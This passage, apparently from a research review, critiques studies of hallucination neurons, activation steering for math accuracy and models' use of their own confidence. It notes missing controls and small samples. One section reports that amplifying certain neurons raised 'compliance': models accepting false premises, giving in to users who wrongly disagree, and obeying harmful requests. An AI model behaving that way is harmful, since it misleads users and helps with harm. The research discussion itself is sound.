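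The contrast at 8 billion parameters is large, but the description of the experiment doesn't give the size of each group or include a random group of the same size. These omissions matter because the donor model was trained to reason at length. Copying all its feed-forward neurons would bring the Instruct model much closer to it, so copying any large or very active group might help, whatever its NEX weights. The changes from redundant neurons are also too small to show harm without a measure of noise.

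Even with those controls, the transplant changes the model for every question, so it can show that certain weights contribute to reasoning ability. It doesn't test whether, of two answers from the same model, the one that relies more on those neurons is more likely to be right, which is what answer selection assumes.

### Neurons that predict hallucination

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons that predict false answers to factual questions. They measured each neuron's contribution at the answer's tokens as

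|*n*ᵢ| ‖**w**ᵢ‖ / ‖*n*₁**w**₁ + *n*₂**w**₂ + …‖

which is the size of what the neuron adds to the hidden state, relative to the size of what its whole layer adds. Unlike NAD's score, this uses the full activation and doesn't depend on which token comes next. They then trained a classifier with a penalty that pushes most neurons' weights to zero, and kept the neurons with positive weights.

Fewer than 0.1% of neurons remained in each of six models. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.002% remained, or roughly ten neurons. Averaged over the six models, a classifier using these neurons identified false answers to trivia questions with 78.8% accuracy, compared with 62.4% for the same number of randomly chosen neurons. On biomedical questions, the accuracies were 71.4% and 58.3%. The main exception was Llama-3.1-8B on questions about invented things, where the random neurons gave higher accuracy, 50.6% compared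 with 43.1%.

Gao and colleagues' training data included only questions that a model got right in all ten samples or wrong in all ten, so no question supplied both a right and a wrong answer. The neurons could therefore partly reflect how difficult a question is or how well the model knows the subject.

To test causation, Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. They measured compliance rather than ordinary accuracy. Compliance meant accepting a false premise, following misleading context, giving in to a user who wrongly disagreed, or obeying a harmful request. It generally rose with the factor, though some curves also fell in places. The average slope was about 3.0 percentage points per unit increase in the factor for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones, or 7 to 9 points over the whole range. Unlike the detection results, the main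 results here include no comparison with randomly chosen neurons. The researchers conclude that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons isn't enough to control hallucination.

*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) tested hallucination directly and included a random-neuron control. It scaled the activations of the selected neurons in three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, using 200 held-out questions per subject area. Switching the neurons off raised the hallucination rate by 0.19 percentage points, although it was expected to lower it, and tripling their activations changed the rate by 0.06 points. Neither change was clearly different from zero. The paper concludes that the neurons are markers of hallucination but can't be used to control it.

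The two results are compatible because the neurons may affect how readily a model goes along with a user without affecting whether it knows who won a particular election. The null result also doesn't rule out a causal role for a larger group that includes these neurons. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) finds that this selection method draws from clusters of correlated neurons. If the activations of ten neurons rise and fall together, the penalty may keep one neuron and drop the other nine, since one is enough for prediction. Switching off that one leaves the other nine, which do much the same thing.

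### Steering a model towards better answers

Dong, Yan and colleagues (2026) made the most direct attempt to improve answers in mathematics, in *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons*. They paired right and wrong solutions to the same problem, to hold difficulty fixed, and calculated the difference in each neuron's average activation. They kept neurons whose average was positive in right solutions and negative in wrong ones, or the reverse, and chose the 50 with the largest differences. As the model writes each token, their method adds a multiple of each chosen neuron's difference to its activation. The method does this only if a separate classifier predicts from the prompt that the model will fail.

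When Dong and colleagues steered Qwen3-1.7B under greedy decoding, its accuracy rose from 47.8% to 60.9% on AIME 2024 and from 40.9% to 54.5% on AIME 2025. Each gain is only three problems, because they had set some problems aside and tested on 23 from 2024 and 22 from 2025. Even under greedy decoding, steering can change an early token, so the steered run is in effect a new random draw. At about 50% accuracy, the number of correct answers in a single draw on 23 problems has a standard deviation of up to 2.4.

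Steering random neurons instead reduced the number of problems solved by three on each set, so the choice of neurons may well matter. But the paper gives only one score per set for random neurons, which doesn't show how much the result depends on the random choice. A larger collection of 150 AIME problems provides better evidence. With steering, the 1.7-billion-parameter model solved eight more of them and Qwen3-4B solved 12 more. Steering the same neurons, which were chosen on AIME, also slightly improved accuracy on programming.

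The gains nearly disappear under ordinary sampling. The table shows accuracy in per cent for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, with the sampling results averaged over four runs.

| Problems | Greedy | Greedy, steered | Sampling | Sampling, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 56.5 | 65.2 | 60.9 | 62.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 63.6 | 77.3 | 75.0 | 76.1 |

Across the four sampling runs, steering produced one more correct answer out of 92 on the first set and one more out of 88 on the second. On AIME 2025, switching from greedy decoding to sampling without steering gained 11.4 points, which is most of what steering gained under greedy decoding. With Qwen3-14B and greedy decoding, steering added no correct answers on one set and one on the other. I think these neurons probably have some effect on reasoning, but it is much smaller than the headline gains suggest.

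In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a direction to add to the hidden states, including the weights of a correctness probe and the average difference between successful and unsuccessful answers. The directions changed the outputs, but none consistently made them more accurate. One small network trained to produce such directions earned a higher reward during training. On new tasks, the model got 23 of 48 answers right with that network's directions, 22 with a random direction of the same size, and 21 with no steering.

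Kirin also trained a small set of extra weights so that adding a fixed direction would be associated with right answers. On 90 new questions, adding the direction raised success by 0.8 points, but it lowered success by 1.1 points in a control version trained with the direction's sign shuffled. The difference of 1.9 points has a 95% interval from −4.4 to 8.1. Both sets of extra weights also lowered the model's accuracy without the direction, by 9.4 and 7.2 points. Comparing results with and without the direction would miss this drop.

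These failures are weak evidence against a causal role. Several of the steering tests used only six to 12 tasks, and the changes to the hidden states were very small. Kirin suggests that the changes may have been too small to work, or that training never linked these directions to outcomes. A probe can also find a direction that correlates with success but doesn't cause it, and pushing the hidden state along that direction may not affect what does.

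### Does the model use its own confidence?

Kirin didn't test whether the model uses the signal that the probe detects. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tested this for a related signal. They argue that because greedy decoding picks the most probable tokens, a model with no other source of confidence could never conclude that its answer was wrong. They accept that it could treat a low probability as a warning. They propose that the model also makes a second, partly independent evaluation once the answer is complete.

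In one experiment, Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions and gave its confidence in each answer. It was then shown its own answer, asked whether that answer was correct, and allowed to answer again. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. The model labeled 98% of its right answers correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had labeled incorrect and 27% of those it had labeled correct, and about a third of all these changes led to the right answer.

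Stated confidence predicted the model's verdict on its answer much better than log-probability did, but it was no better at predicting whether the first answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.74 compared with 0.76 for log-probability. The second evaluation seems more useful for predicting what the model will do than whether it is correct.

The causal test focused on the line break right after the answer. Its hidden state can reflect the question and the answer but not the later instruction to check them. Kumaran and colleagues replaced the answer's initial vectors with averages, which removed nearly all of the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. They measured this ability by *d′*, which is zero when the verdicts don't separate the two at all, and it fell from 1.17 to 0.09. They then restored the original hidden state at one token and one layer:

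| Restored token | Best *d′* | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the answer | 1.23 | About 100% |
| Line break after the answer | 0.89 | 74% |
| Next token after the line break | About 0.09 | None |

The last row shows that a token can be used to predict the verdict without causing it. A probe could predict the verdict from the token after the line break, but restoring that token's hidden state had no effect.

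Removing information can be equally misleading. When the researchers replaced only the line break's hidden state with an average, *d′* hardly changed. Doing the same to the answer's last token at layer 27 left a *d′* of 0.82, and doing it to both tokens left 0.31. The two tokens seem to carry some of the same information, so replacing the line break alone has little effect while the other token is intact. Removing one of several correlated hallucination neurons could likewise have little effect, even if that neuron plays a causal role.

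The experiment shows that the model uses information stored at the line break when it judges its answer. But the experiment doesn't isolate confidence, because it restores the whole hidden state, which may also include which answer the model gave. It also measured only how the interventions changed the verdict, not whether the revised answer was right. And the model was responding to a direct request to check its work, so it may behave differently in the middle of a long solution.

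*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that steering models' internal activations changed how often they declined to answer, and that a shift in confidence accounted for 67% of the effect. This is good evidence that models use confidence to decide whether to answer, but declining more often doesn't make a model better at finding the right answer.

### Agreement is a relation between runs

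All these interventions change a single run of the model. Cross-sample agreement compares separate runs that don't influence each other, so it can't affect any of them.

Runs that reach the right answer might resemble each other because they use the same neurons, and those neurons might help the model solve the problem. To test this, a researcher could find neurons that are active in the most typical runs but not in the outliers, then amplify or suppress them in new runs. As a control, the researcher could do the same to an equal number of randomly chosen neurons with similar activity.

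The test would have to measure accuracy, because the intervention can raise agreement by itself. Suppose two answers activate 1,000 neurons each and share 400, which gives a Jaccard index of 400/1,600, or 0.25. If the researcher forces another 500 neurons to activate in both, the index rises to 900/2,100, or 0.43, whether or not either answer is right.
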